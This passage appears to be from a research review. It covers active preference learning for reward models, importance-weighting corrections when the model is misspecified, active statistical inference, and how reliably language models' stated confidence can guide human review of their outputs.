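Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D-optimality wastes labels on comparisons whose winner is already clear. Their rule picks the pair with the largest value of

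margin of error − size of the predicted gap.

The example below shows how it differs from two simpler rules.

| Pair | Predicted gap | Margin of error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A rule based only on the widest margin of error chooses A, although it is already clear which response wins. Uncertainty sampling chooses C, although the data already show that the two responses are almost equal. Zhao and Jun's rule chooses B, where either response could still turn out to be much better than the other.

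They prove that this can save many labels. Suppose there are 100 unrelated comparisons, 99 with a true gap of 1 and one with a true gap of 0.1. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, a rule that always reduces the widest margin needs about 10,000 labels to identify every winner, while theirs needs about 200. The proof assumes that the preference model is correct.

Their main experiment is more relevant to a wrong model because it used recorded labels from the Anthropic data rather than labels generated by a formula. They kept the language model fixed, trained only a linear layer on top of it, and requested labels in batches of 50. Over 50 runs, reward models trained with their query rule predicted held-out choices better than those trained with random sampling or four other query rules. Uncertainty sampling started slowly but nearly caught up, while D-optimality started well and then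 improved little. The held-out pairs came from the same collection as the training pairs, so the test doesn't measure how the reward model would perform on different prompts.

Zhao and Jun also used the trained reward models to pick the best of eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Two larger reward models scored the picks, and on average the new rule beat all five alternatives, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

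In a separate simulation where the Bradley-Terry model was correct, uncertainty sampling did far worse than every other rule. It kept querying 40 close pairs that were mostly informative about the same combination of features, and it neglected the other 60. The score was the share of pairs whose winner the learner could name with confidence, so uncertainty sampling did badly mainly because its estimates were imprecise.

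Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, compared pair-selection schemes entirely in simulation. They gave each of 100 items a fixed true value and drew the answers from a formula like Bradley-Terry, with some ties added. Their best scheme, Swiss InfoGain, runs a tournament that favours pairs with a predicted win probability close to one half. It used fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and Bradley-Terry with random pairs overtook it only after more than 17,500.

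Better pairing can't explain all of this sevenfold saving. On the usual Elo scale, ignoring ties, an even match between these items carries only about 1.4 times as much information as an average random pair. The rest probably comes from differences in how the methods turn answers into scores. The test measured success by the correlation between estimated and true values. Stretching the scale doesn't change that correlation, so the test couldn't have detected the inflated spread that adaptive pairing produced in school assessments.

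### When the judge is a biased model

Du and colleagues give a formula for how a query rule changes the effect of a model judge's errors. For a comparison z, let

- δ(z) be the judge's probability of choosing the first response minus people's probability of choosing it,
- X(z) be the difference between the two responses' features, and
- ω(z) be how many times as often the query rule selects z as z occurs in a reference set, which is the inverse of the importance weight.

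The average of δ(z)X(z) measures how strongly the judge's errors pull the fitted reward away from human preferences. Selection changes it as follows:

pull on the selected pairs = pull on the reference pairs + average of (ω(z) − 1) δ(z) X(z),

where the last average is over the reference pairs.

In the earlier example, a judge's errors about length cancelled until the query rule drew 80% of its pairs from one half of the comparisons, so ω is 1.6 in that half and 0.4 in the other. If the difference in length is always 1, δ(z)X(z) is 0.1 in the first half and −0.1 in the second. The pull on the reference pairs is then zero, and the last term is (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.1)/2 = 0.06.

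Du and colleagues correct for this by modelling people and the judge together. People's log-odds of choosing the first response are X·θ, where θ is the reward to be learned. The judge's log-odds are X·θ + W·a, where W describes the features the judge may overvalue or undervalue and a gives the strength of each bias. A small set of human labels helps separate θ from a.

Some comparisons are poor at separating the two, because a change in the reward and a change in the judge's bias would have almost the same effect on the answers. With one reward parameter and one bias parameter, the useful information is

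A − C²/D,

where A is the information about the reward if the bias were known, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much they overlap. Suppose one set of comparisons has A = 100, D = 100 and C = 90. It leaves only 19 units for the reward. Another set with A = 70 and no overlap leaves all 70. A rule that ignores the bias would choose the first set, and the corrected rule would choose the second.

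The corrected rule, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the behaviour of a model trained on it. Du and colleagues tested it on 49,635 archived Chatbot Arena comparisons with 17 model judges, using budgets of 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels. Regret in the table measures how far the behaviour implied by the learned reward is from that implied by a reference reward fitted to separate human comparisons.

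| Query rule | Regret (thousandths) | Accuracy on human choices |
|---|---|---|
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |
| D-optimality | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD without the adjustment for bias | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| Random sampling | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 13.42 | 57.10% |

NAOD's regret was 29.1% lower than the unadjusted version's. Both used the same joint model to interpret the answers, so the difference comes from which comparisons each chose. NAOD's regret was also 59% lower than random sampling's. Uncertainty sampling did worse than collecting no new labels.

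The practical benefit is less certain. NAOD was only 0.05 percentage points more accurate than random sampling at predicting human choices. Du and colleagues calculated regret from the fitted rewards and did not train a language model on them. They also assume that human preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, so NAOD corrects for a biased judge but not for cyclic preferences or other departures from that model.

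NAOD depends on a good description of the judge's biases as well. In the Arena test, the learner worked this out from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which don't count towards the budgets above. If n is the number of new judge labels and m the number of earlier examples, the expected regret is approximately

Φ/n + K/m.

The constant Φ reflects random variation in the new labels, and K reflects errors in the description of the judge. NAOD can have a smaller Φ than the unadjusted design but a larger K. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels and 960 new human labels, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted design when there were few earlier examples (small m), about equally well when m equaled n, and better once m was twice n. A project with a new judge and little human data could therefore do better without the adjustment.

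### What this means for collecting human feedback

Uncertainty about which response people will prefer is a poor reason, by itself, to ask them to compare a pair. It can select near-identical responses, or many pairs whose labels give the same information. The rules that beat random sampling also took into account how much the responses differed or how precisely the learner had already estimated the gap between their scores. Those wins came from training a small model on top of fixed features, where uncertainty can be estimated fairly well. Online DPO changes the language model itself, and there the evidence doesn't support using active selection by default.

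Little of the evidence comes from people. Oh and colleagues used model judges, and Shen and colleagues used a reward model. Zhao and Jun replayed archived comparisons, as did Du and colleagues, so their learners could choose only among existing pairs. A stronger test would have one group of annotators compare pairs selected by a query rule and another group compare pairs drawn at random, train a language model on each group's answers, and have other people compare the two models' responses to new prompts.

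To tell whether a wrong model made active querying do worse than random sampling, researchers would also have to vary the flexibility of the reward model, as with classifiers. Existing studies vary the query rule, the judge or the language model, but none isolates the effect of how well the preference model can fit what people want. The cases where active querying did worse in online DPO are consistent with misspecification, but equally consistent with a query rule that picks uninformative pairs.

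The value of a query rule also depends on the price of a label. The contractors in the 2017 experiments needed only three to five seconds for an average comparison, and Christiano and colleagues noted that computing already cost about as much as the contractors' labour, so a query rule could save little money. If a doctor needs ten minutes to compare two medical answers, even a modest reduction in labels could pay for a great deal of computing.

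## Which corrections keep active querying from doing worse than random?

Bach showed that importance weights make the learner converge to the best fit the model allows, even when the model is wrong, provided every case has a positive chance of being queried. But the weights also add noise, sometimes enough to make the corrected learner do worse than both random sampling and the uncorrected learner.

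### What the weights cost

In another version of the example that fits a straight line to y = x², the pool has 1,000 evenly spaced values of x. The learner draws a tenth of its queries at random from the pool and splits the rest evenly between −1 and 1. Each value in between makes up 1/1,000 of the target distribution but only 1/10,000 of the queries, so its weight, the ratio of the two, is 10. Each end makes up about 45% of the queries, so its weight is about 0.002. These weights change the fitted line's limit from y = 0.93 to y = 1/3, the best fit.

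However, the 90 labels from the ends now have a combined weight of 0.2, while the 10 random labels have a weight of 10 each. The estimate from all 100 labels is therefore about as precise as one from ten random labels.

This is close to the worst case when one tenth of the queries are random. When a share τ is random, no weight can exceed 1/τ, and in the long run the weighted learner needs at most about 1/τ times as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. It can also need fewer labels than random sampling, as in Sugiyama's experiments, where the learner spread its queries along a bell curve instead of putting them at two points.

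Without a random share, the weights have no upper limit. Suppose a laboratory wants to estimate what share of its molecules bind, and the true share is 1%. All the binders are of a kind that its model gives a very low probability of binding, so the laboratory queries them at a hundredth of their natural rate. They make up one query in 10,000 and have a weight of 100. With 100 labels, the laboratory finds no binder in 99% of runs and estimates 0%. In almost all the other runs it finds exactly one, which raises the estimate to 100%. The weights keep the average over many runs at the correct 1%, but every individual estimate is badly wrong. The laboratory would need about 10,000 labels to match the precision of 100 random ones.

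### Querying in proportion to disagreement

Beygelzimer and colleagues avoid this problem by basing the query probability on disagreement among many candidate models instead of one model's confidence. Their method, importance-weighted active learning, receives cases one at a time:

1. It keeps every member of the class whose weighted loss so far is close to the lowest.
2. For each new case, it finds the largest difference in loss between any two of these candidates, under whichever label makes the difference larger. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so this difference can serve as the query probability p.
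3. It requests the label with probability p and, if it does, gives the label a weight of 1/p.
4. It refits the model to the weighted labels.

For example, suppose the loss is the squared gap between the predicted probability of "yes" and the label (1 for "yes", 0 for "no"), and the candidates' predictions for a case range from 0.6 to 0.9. If the label is "yes", the losses at the two extremes are 0.16 and 0.01, a difference of 0.15. If it is "no", they are 0.36 and 0.81, a difference of 0.45. The learner uses the larger difference, so it requests the label with probability 0.45 and gives a requested label a weight of 1/0.45, or about 2.2.

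A case gets a large weight only if the candidates have almost the same loss on it. When the learner compares two candidates, it multiplies the small difference between their losses by the weight, and the product never exceeds 1, so no single label can swing the comparison the way the one binder did.

The method's guarantee holds for any data distribution and any finite class, however wrong. With high probability, the best fit stays among the candidates, and the learner's loss approaches the best fit's about as fast, per case seen, as if it had labelled every case. The number of labels it saves depends on the problem. If even the best fit has a high loss, the learner has to keep labelling a steady share of the cases.

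Practical versions only approximate the disagreement to save computation, but a second guarantee covers them. The learner converges to the best fit under any rule for setting query probabilities, as long as those probabilities never fall below a fixed floor, p. Under the worst-case bound, the learner may need up to 2/p² times as many cases as ordinary learning, or 200 times as many when p is 10%.

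In tests on 2,000 images of handwritten 3s and 5s, Beygelzimer and colleagues' main version performed about as well as a learner with all the labels while requesting fewer than a third of them. A simpler version, which measured disagreement among ten decision trees and kept the chance of requesting each label at 10% or higher, needed 65.6% of the labels. Neither test varied how wrong the model was, so they are better evidence that the method saves labels than that it corrects for a wrong model.

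### Why the correction can hurt a large network

Most applications choose from a fixed pool and never label the same case twice. Ordinary importance weights are then slightly wrong, because the pool changes with every query. Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, derived two estimators of the average loss that allow for this. The better one, LURE, gives the m-th of M labels from a pool of N cases the weight

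v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1),

where q is the probability with which the learner chose that case from those remaining. Random sampling makes every weight 1. With 100 labels from a pool of 1,000, a first query chosen at five times the random rate gets a weight of 0.28, and one chosen at a tenth of the random rate gets 9.1.

LURE is unbiased only if every remaining case has some chance of being selected. Uncertainty sampling always picks the top-ranked case, so the others have no chance. Farquhar and colleagues suggest either drawing cases with probabilities that rise with their scores or occasionally querying at random.

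For a straight line fitted to curved data, training with the corrected loss gave a lower test loss than ordinary training on the same queries. The next test used a Bayesian neural network with about 80,000 parameters, trained on handwritten digits, some of them mislabelled. The correction again removed the bias from the estimated loss, and its estimates were no noisier than the uncorrected ones, but the networks trained with it did slightly worse on test images. In three variations of this experiment, results with the correction were similar to or slightly worse than results without it.

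Farquhar and colleagues attribute this to two opposing biases. Active querying picks hard cases, which makes the average loss look too high. Overfitting makes it look too low, because a network fits its training data better than new data. For the line, overfitting was negligible and the selection bias was large. For the digits, the two biases were about the same size, so removing the selection bias left nothing to offset the overfitting bias. They conclude that the selection bias worked as a kind of regularisation.

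The measurements fit this account but don't establish it. Two errors in the estimated loss can cancel without improving the fitted network, since adding the same amount to every network's loss wouldn't change which one has the lowest. A simpler reason to expect little benefit is that a network that can fit all its labels has little need to trade one case off against another, so the weights should have little effect. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found that weights affected image classifiers mainly early in training, and that a penalty on large parameters restored some of their effect. This can explain why a correction has no effect, but not why it makes results worse.

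More recently, Kalkanli, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025), in *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning*, applied Farquhar and colleagues' correction to handwritten digits with four ways of selecting cases. It again did harm, lowering accuracy compared with ordinary training. Their own method adds a term to the training objective for how likely the learner was to select the cases it did. With uncertainty sampling, this method raised accuracy after 100 labels by an average of 6% when the learner queried one case at a time and 10.5% when it queried ten.

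This term probably does not correct the sampling. The learner chose each case using an earlier version of the model, so the choice provides no extra information about the parameters it is now estimating. When selection probabilities rise exponentially with uncertainty, the term as used in the experiments just rewards the model for being less confident about its labelled cases. This is a form of regularisation, which small networks with 100 labels may need.

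### Estimating an average instead of training a model

Farquhar and colleagues recommend their correction more firmly for testing a finished model, because a fixed model can't overfit its test labels. If the learner could draw test cases in exact proportion to their losses, every weighted loss would be the same, and a few labels would be enough to find the average loss over the whole pool. No one knows the losses in advance, but a good guess at them can still make the estimate less noisy. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) applies the estimator to language models, and *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) adds a second model's predictions to it.

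Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the same idea to estimate quantities such as an approval rate or a regression coefficient. Suppose a pollster has background information on n people but can survey only some of them. A model f predicts everyone's answer, and the pollster surveys each person with a probability π(X) that depends on their background X. The estimated average is

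average over all n people of [f(X) + (Y − f(X)) · ξ/π(X)],

where Y is the person's true answer and ξ is 1 if the pollster surveyed them and 0 otherwise. The model fills in the missing answers, and the weighted surveys correct its mistakes. The estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. A bad model instead shows up in the variance,

(1/n) · (Var(Y) + average of (Y − f(X))² · (1/π(X) − 1)).

The variance is lowest when π is proportional to the typical size of the model's error for people with that background. Zrnic and Candès report needing over 80% fewer labels than classical methods.

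As with the rare binders, the danger is that the model is wrong about people it was confident about, so a large error is divided by a small π. Suppose the pollster can survey a tenth of the population, half the population approves, and the model's average squared error is 0.1. The model's predicted error rate is near zero for one half of the people and high for the other, so the pollster surveys 1% of the first half and 19% of the second. The table gives the variance multiplied by n, first when the errors fall where the model predicts and then when they are equally common in both halves.

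| Survey probabilities | Errors as expected | Errors equally common |
|---|---|---|
| 1% and 19% | 0.70 | 5.41 |
| 5.5% and 14.5% | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 10% and 10% | 1.15 | 1.15 |

Trusting the model's confidence reduces the variance by 39% if that confidence is justified and multiplies it by almost five if it isn't. Surveying a random tenth and ignoring the model would give 2.5. Moving halfway to uniform sampling, as in the middle row, keeps about two thirds of the reduction and avoids most of the increase.

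### Choosing a point on the path

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, choose how far to move towards uniform sampling from the data. They define a path of sampling rules that all use the same expected number of labels. At one end, ρ = 0, is the active rule, and at the other, ρ = 1, is uniform sampling. The table's middle row is the point ρ = 0.5 on the linear path, which averages the two rules. They recommend the geometric path, on which the probabilities are proportional to

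π(X)^(1−ρ) × (uniform probability)^ρ,

because it gave the best results in their tests.

The variance depends on ρ only through the average of e²(X)/π(X), where e²(X) is the model's expected squared error for people with background X. The method spends part of the budget on an initial batch of labels, uses them to estimate e², and picks the ρ that minimizes this average. Li and colleagues prove that if the chosen ρ converges to the best one, then in the limit of a large sample the estimate's variance is no greater than under either uniform or active sampling. If the best ρ lies strictly between 0 and 1, the variance is lower than under either.

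The convergence proof for the chosen ρ requires a single best ρ (proved for both paths), sampling probabilities that stay above some positive floor, and an estimate of e² that converges to the truth. The last condition can fail because the model of the errors can be misspecified too. If the pollster sets the survey probabilities in proportion to the estimated errors, the correction fails completely, because the method evaluates the active rule with the same estimates that produced it and always picks ρ = 0.

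As a safeguard, Li and colleagues pick the ρ with the smallest worst-case variance when the estimated squared errors can change by up to a total of c. A larger c moves the rule towards uniform sampling. They set c by cross-validation, checking candidate values on labels held back from the fit. The theorem doesn't cover this step, and they acknowledge that a poor choice of c can leave the rule too close to uniform or too far from it.

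They tested the method on a Pew survey taken after the 2020 US presidential election, estimating approval of Joe Biden's political messaging over 500 trials. When the model had little training data, active sampling gave a less precise estimate than uniform sampling, and its precision varied much more between trials. Robust sampling beat both. As the initial batch grew and the error estimates improved, active sampling overtook uniform sampling and the chosen ρ fell. The results were similar for census data on age and income, and for three tasks that used GPT-4o's stated confidence to choose which texts people should label.

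In one simulation, the estimated errors were half their true size in one region and a quarter too large elsewhere. With 1,400 labels, active sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,213, a loss of 13%, while robust sampling was as precise as uniform sampling with 1,491, a gain of 6.5%. Robust sampling helped here mainly by avoiding the loss.

### A fixed random share is not always enough

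A simpler precaution is to fix the mixture of uniform and uncertainty-based sampling in advance. In *Pro-Active Inference*, Wu, Nair and colleagues (2026) chose each label from the whole remaining pool, with half of the selection probability spread evenly and half in proportion to the model's uncertainty. They compared this method with two kinds of uniform sampling, one that does not use the model and one that uses its predictions but not its uncertainty.

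On seven data sets, with budgets from 2.5% to 25% of the pool, the active method beat plain uniform sampling on five and lost on two at every budget. The two were a screen of molecules for activity against HIV and a Pew survey about online scams. Against uniform sampling with predictions, it lost on those two and on a malware data set.

On those three data sets, updating the model after the first label was expected to make its predictions worse. When Wu and colleagues kept the initial model fixed, the active method beat uniform sampling with predictions on all three. The losses therefore seem to have come from how the model learned during sampling, a problem that making a share of the queries random doesn't fix. Wu and colleagues did not test robust sampling.

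They left out an eighth data set because its error bars were unreliable. It contained 142,404 card transactions, of which 223 were fraudulent, and the model gave 39 of the frauds a probability below 1%. With a budget of 2.5%, the 95% confidence intervals of three active methods contained the true fraud rate in only 63% to 82% of runs, compared with 92% for both kinds of uniform sampling.

Wu and colleagues suspect that the active methods often missed the 39 frauds. Even when half the selection probability is spread evenly, a case the model is sure about can be half as likely to be queried as under uniform sampling. If this were true of all 39 frauds, a run would miss all of them about 61% of the time. In those runs, the estimate would be too low and the interval too narrow, because the labels that show the large errors would be missing.

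### Cheaper habits

Choosing a share of the queries at random mainly protects against missing part of the data, such as the small group that uncertainty sampling could overlook in Dasgupta and Hsu's example. It also makes importance weights possible and limits their size. Alternatively, the learner can fit a second model to the randomly chosen points alone. If those points take up half the label budget, this model is as good as one trained by random sampling with half the labels, however the learner uses the other half.

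A random held-out test set shows whether something has gone wrong, though it doesn't improve the model. When binary search settled on a cutoff with 25% error, testing 20 random molecules would have had a 99.7% chance of exposing at least one mistake, using a tenth of the laboratory's budget. Smaller errors take more labels to detect. If the error is 1%, a 95% chance of seeing at least one mistake requires about 300 test labels. These labels have to stay out of both training and query selection, so a small project may not be able to set many aside.

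Of these corrections, only enlarging the model class reduces the misfit itself. The table compares it with the others for y = x² and a noise variance of 100. In the mixed rows, half the labels come from random points and half from the ends of the range.

| Model and labels | Error at 1,000 labels | Error at 10,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, all at the ends | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Line, mixed, no weights | 0.35 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
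| Line, mixed, weighted | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Line, random | 0.29 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| Quadratic, random | 0.30 | 0.03 | 0 |
| Quadratic, at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.21 | 0.02 | 0 |

The weights make the mixed design worse at 1,000 labels and better at 10,000, but it never does as well as random sampling. The quadratic's extra coefficient adds noise, so under random sampling it does better than the line only from about 1,100 labels. But because the quadratic model includes the true function, the learner can choose queries that reduce noise without changing what the fit converges to. Putting a quarter of the labels at each end and half in the middle does better than everything else in the table.

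This works so well because the missing term was known. If the truth also contained an x⁴ term, the quadratic model would also be wrong. The learner also has to adopt the larger class before it chooses its queries, because labels at −1 and 1 alone can't determine a quadratic's three coefficients.

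## Can people rely on a model to say when it needs checking?

People often can't check everything a deployed model produces, so they check the outputs it marks as uncertain. This is uncertainty sampling again, but the aim is to catch mistakes rather than train a model. If the model's uncertainty is a poor guide to where it makes mistakes, reviewers will miss many of them and may misjudge how often it fails.

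Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 380 (3.8%) of which are wrong. It marks 1,000 as unsure, and people have time to check 1,000. If the model's confidence is informative, 200 (20%) of the outputs marked unsure and 180 (2%) of the other 9,000 might be wrong. If its confidence is misleading, those numbers might be 20 (2%) and 360 (4%). The table shows how many errors the reviewers should expect to find.

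| Outputs checked | Informative confidence | Misleading confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 unsure | 200 | 20 |
| 1,000 at random | 38 | 38 |
| 800 unsure and 200 sure | 164 | 24 |

Reviewers need to check some of a model's sure outputs to learn how often those are wrong. If they check only its 1,000 unsure outputs and find 20 errors, they may think the model is excellent, since 98% of even its least certain outputs are right. But the error rate among its 9,000 sure outputs could be 0.1%, which would mean 9 undetected errors, or 4%, which would mean 360. They would know just as little about the sure outputs if they had found 200 errors among the unsure ones.

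In the 800–200 split, checks of the sure outputs find about 4 errors if confidence is informative and 8 if it is misleading. Either count is too small to measure the error rate precisely, but large enough to show that the sure outputs are not nearly flawless. If 4% of them are wrong, the chance of finding fewer than two errors in 200 checks is about 0.3%. When confidence is informative, reviewers using this split miss 36 of the 200 errors they would otherwise have found.

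The reviewers also have to weight their results. Each sure output they check represents 45 sure outputs (9,000/200), and each unsure one represents 1.25 unsure outputs. The estimated total is then 160 × 1.25 + 4 × 45 = 380 errors in the first case and 16 × 1.25 + 8 × 45 = 380 in the second. Without weights, the reviewers would estimate error rates of 16.4% and 2.4% from the same checks.

### How well does reported confidence track errors?

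People can use a model's confidence to decide what to check as long as wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence than right ones. The confidence doesn't have to be calibrated, which would mean matching how often the model is right. Researchers measure how well confidence ranks outputs with the AUROC, the chance that a random wrong output has lower confidence than a random right one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 means the ranking is no better than chance, and 1 means every wrong output has lower confidence than every right one. In the example, the AUROC is 0.72 for the informative model and 0.48 for the misleading one.

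A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, with an estimate for each. Its estimates averaged 62% for the 87 conjectures that were clearly stated and still open, but it settled only nine of them (10%).

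The AUROC was 0.71, close to that of the informative model above. The model settled 24% of the conjectures it had rated at 75% or higher, and 7% of the rest. Because there were only nine successes, the AUROC has a standard error of about 0.1. The model also made its forecasts before its attempts, so they are better evidence about which problems to give it than about which finished answers to check.

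ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their stated confidence by the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). This is the Brier score, and lower is better. Guessing among four options and always stating 25% gives 0.1875. Five of the models did worse than that. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer at 0.105.

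The Brier score depends partly on accuracy, so a good score doesn't by itself prove that a model can pick out its own errors. But Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview answered 82.7% of the questions correctly, and a model with that accuracy could score no better than 0.143 if it stated the same confidence every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored better than that, so its confidence must have carried information about individual answers. The worst model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 and stated a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its answers.

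*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) found that higher confidence generally went with higher accuracy, but all eight models tested on MMMU-Pro, a set of hard questions with images, were overconfident. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 10 percentage points for the best-calibrated model and by as much as 60 for others.

If people check only the answers a model says it is unsure about, some small models may give them almost nothing to check. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) notes that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A model may still contain better information about its accuracy than it states. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's internal activity encodes a well-calibrated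 estimate of its accuracy, but that this estimate is almost unrelated to the signal that sets its stated confidence. Reviewers could use the estimate only if they had access to the model's internals.

### Confidence on unfamiliar material

A model's confidence can become a less reliable guide to its errors when the text differs from its training data. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) tested models that pick out names in financial text. On text like its training data, one model's confidence detected errors with an AUROC of 0.92, but this fell to 0.63 on news and 0.62 on tweets. A second model's AUROC fell less, from 0.80 to 0.69 on news and 0.72 on tweets, so its confidence was the better guide on unfamiliar text.

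The same tests measured how often a model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly. Low and middle levels of agreement matched accuracy well, even on unfamiliar text. But at the highest levels, more agreement went with lower accuracy. Reviewers who skipped those answers would be in the same position as the people with the misleading model.

*Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports that when biomedical questions became much harder, the AUROC fell to about 0.5, so low confidence no longer indicated errors at all.

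Some changes of subject do less damage than this. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted a correction to confidence on one data set and applied it to others without refitting. Results improved for all three confidence signals and every pair of data sets. *CALIBER* (2026) trained models on mathematics to state better-calibrated confidence, and part of the gain carried over to science and trivia questions. But better calibration does not always help people choose what to check. A correction that only rescales confidence, for example by turning every 90% into 70%, leaves the outputs in the same order, so people would check the same ones.

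A cutoff for what to check may not carry over to new questions either. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) set cutoffs meant to keep the error rate among accepted answers below a limit. When the test moved from one collection of general-knowledge questions to another, the method accepted no answers, even with labelled examples from the new collection. This avoids accepting wrong answers, but people would have to check every answer themselves.

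### When confidence is worth following

Despite these failures, checking the outputs a model is unsure about is often a good way to find errors. In the opening example, it finds 162 more errors than a random check if the model's confidence is informative and 18 fewer if it is misleading. Reviewers who think there is more than a 10% chance that confidence is informative should therefore expect to find more errors by checking the unsure outputs. The loss is also limited, because a random check would have found only 38 errors.

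The idea of having a model flag cases that need checking is much older than language models. *READY or Not* (2026) traces it to Chow's rule for when a classifier should decline to answer. Recent systems add intermediate steps. For example, the system in *Cascaded Language Models for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making* (2025) can pass a case from one model to another and then to a human expert, depending on how confident each model is in the answer.

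In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit of checking the riskiest answers first. They used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them deliberately made wrong, and reviewers could check 144. Random checking missed 80% of the wrong answers, while checking the riskiest missed 60.5%. Even a perfect ranking would have missed 60%, because 144 checks can't cover 360 errors. About 142 of the 144 answers ranked riskiest were wrong. However, the risk score came from comparing each answer with its source, not from the confidence of the model that wrote it. Planted errors may also be easier to spot than natural ones.

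Finding an error is less useful if nobody can correct it. Park and colleagues therefore tried a second ranking, which multiplied the risk by the error's severity and by how easily the evidence allowed a correction. With the same number of checks, it found about 102 correctable errors instead of 43. But in a breakdown of one run, it selected none of the 60 answers that overstated the scope of a finding, because such errors are hard to correct.

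A model judge's confidence ratings can also help people decide which of its verdicts to review. In *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (2026), a language model judged which of two stories was more like a third and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. When its confidence was 2 or 3, it agreed with human annotators about as often as chance would predict. It rated its confidence 5 for most comparisons, and on those it agreed with confident annotators 95% to 97% of the time. Having people review the verdicts rated 2 or 3 would therefore catch many bad ones with little effort. A rating of 4 was harder to interpret, because agreement was moderate with hesitant annotators but only at chance with confident ones.

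A judge's confidence is harder to rely on when the judge has more options. When a judge picked the best of 20 responses in simulations for *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026), higher confidence no longer reliably meant more agreement with people. Higher confidence did still mean that the judge's top three were more likely to include the response people preferred.

*Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* (2026) trains a separate estimator, rather than relying on a judge's own confidence, to decide when a stronger judge should take over from a weaker one. When the target was 85% agreement with people, this method met it more often than the other confidence measures tested.

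### Errors that no one checks

A system that sends doubtful outputs to people receives feedback only on those outputs. Mirrokni, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Edit Discovery in Human–AI Interactions*, study how to choose which answers an editor should see when each check costs something. If the chance that each answer needs an edit were known, the best rule would be to send an answer when

chance of an edit > α + β × cost of the check,

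where α and β depend on the budget and on how many unnecessary checks the editor will accept.

In practice the system has to learn these chances as it goes, and it can send the editor answers that need no change or skip answers that do. In the opening example, where people check all the unsure outputs, 80% of the checks are unnecessary if confidence is informative and 98% if it is misleading. The error rates among the skipped outputs are 2% and 4% respectively. Mirrokni and colleagues prove that their method keeps the rate of unnecessary checks near a chosen limit and never exceeds the editor's budget. They can't guarantee a limit on skipped errors, because nobody observes those once the system is in use. They could count them only on benchmarks with known answers, where their method offered a better trade-off than asking a language model which answers to send.

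The system in *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) learns how accurate a language model is at each level of confidence, using feedback from the cases it has sent to people. If such a system initially overestimated the model's accuracy at the highest confidence level and never sent any of those cases to people, it would never get the feedback needed to correct that estimate. The classifier that queried only near its own boundary never found group B for the same reason.

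Choi and colleagues avoid this by using confidence only to sort the outputs into groups. People check a random sample from every group, and each group's error rate is weighted by the group's size, as in the 800–200 split. The estimate is right on average even if the confidence is meaningless. Robust sampling also limits the damage from bad confidence, by making the outputs' chances of being checked more equal.

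The accuracy of an audit depends heavily on how people divide their checks between the confidence groups. Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to MMLU-Pro questions, using 200 checks. The typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 percentage points when the checks were split equally between the groups, and 2.5 when they were split in proportion to group size. A simple random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points, so sorting by confidence helped slightly with the proportional split but made the estimate worse with the equal one.

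The 800–200 split has the same drawback when used to measure the overall error rate. If confidence is informative, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 0.6 for 1,000 random checks, though the split finds over four times as many errors.

A second model can't simply take over the checking, because people still have to measure how often it accepts wrong answers and rejects right ones. On MMLU-Pro, Choi and colleagues found that using a model judge could require fewer human labels than checking a random sample directly in only six of 56 pairings of a model with a judge. They found no such pairings on MMMU-Pro.

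### The search for unknown unknowns

Researchers were looking for confident errors well before today's language models. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, follow Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost in calling low-confidence errors "known unknowns" and high-confidence errors "unknown unknowns". Their example is a classifier trained only on black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates these dogs and cats perfectly, so the classifier labels a white dog a cat with high confidence. Active learning won't find this mistake, because the classifier is sure about white dogs.

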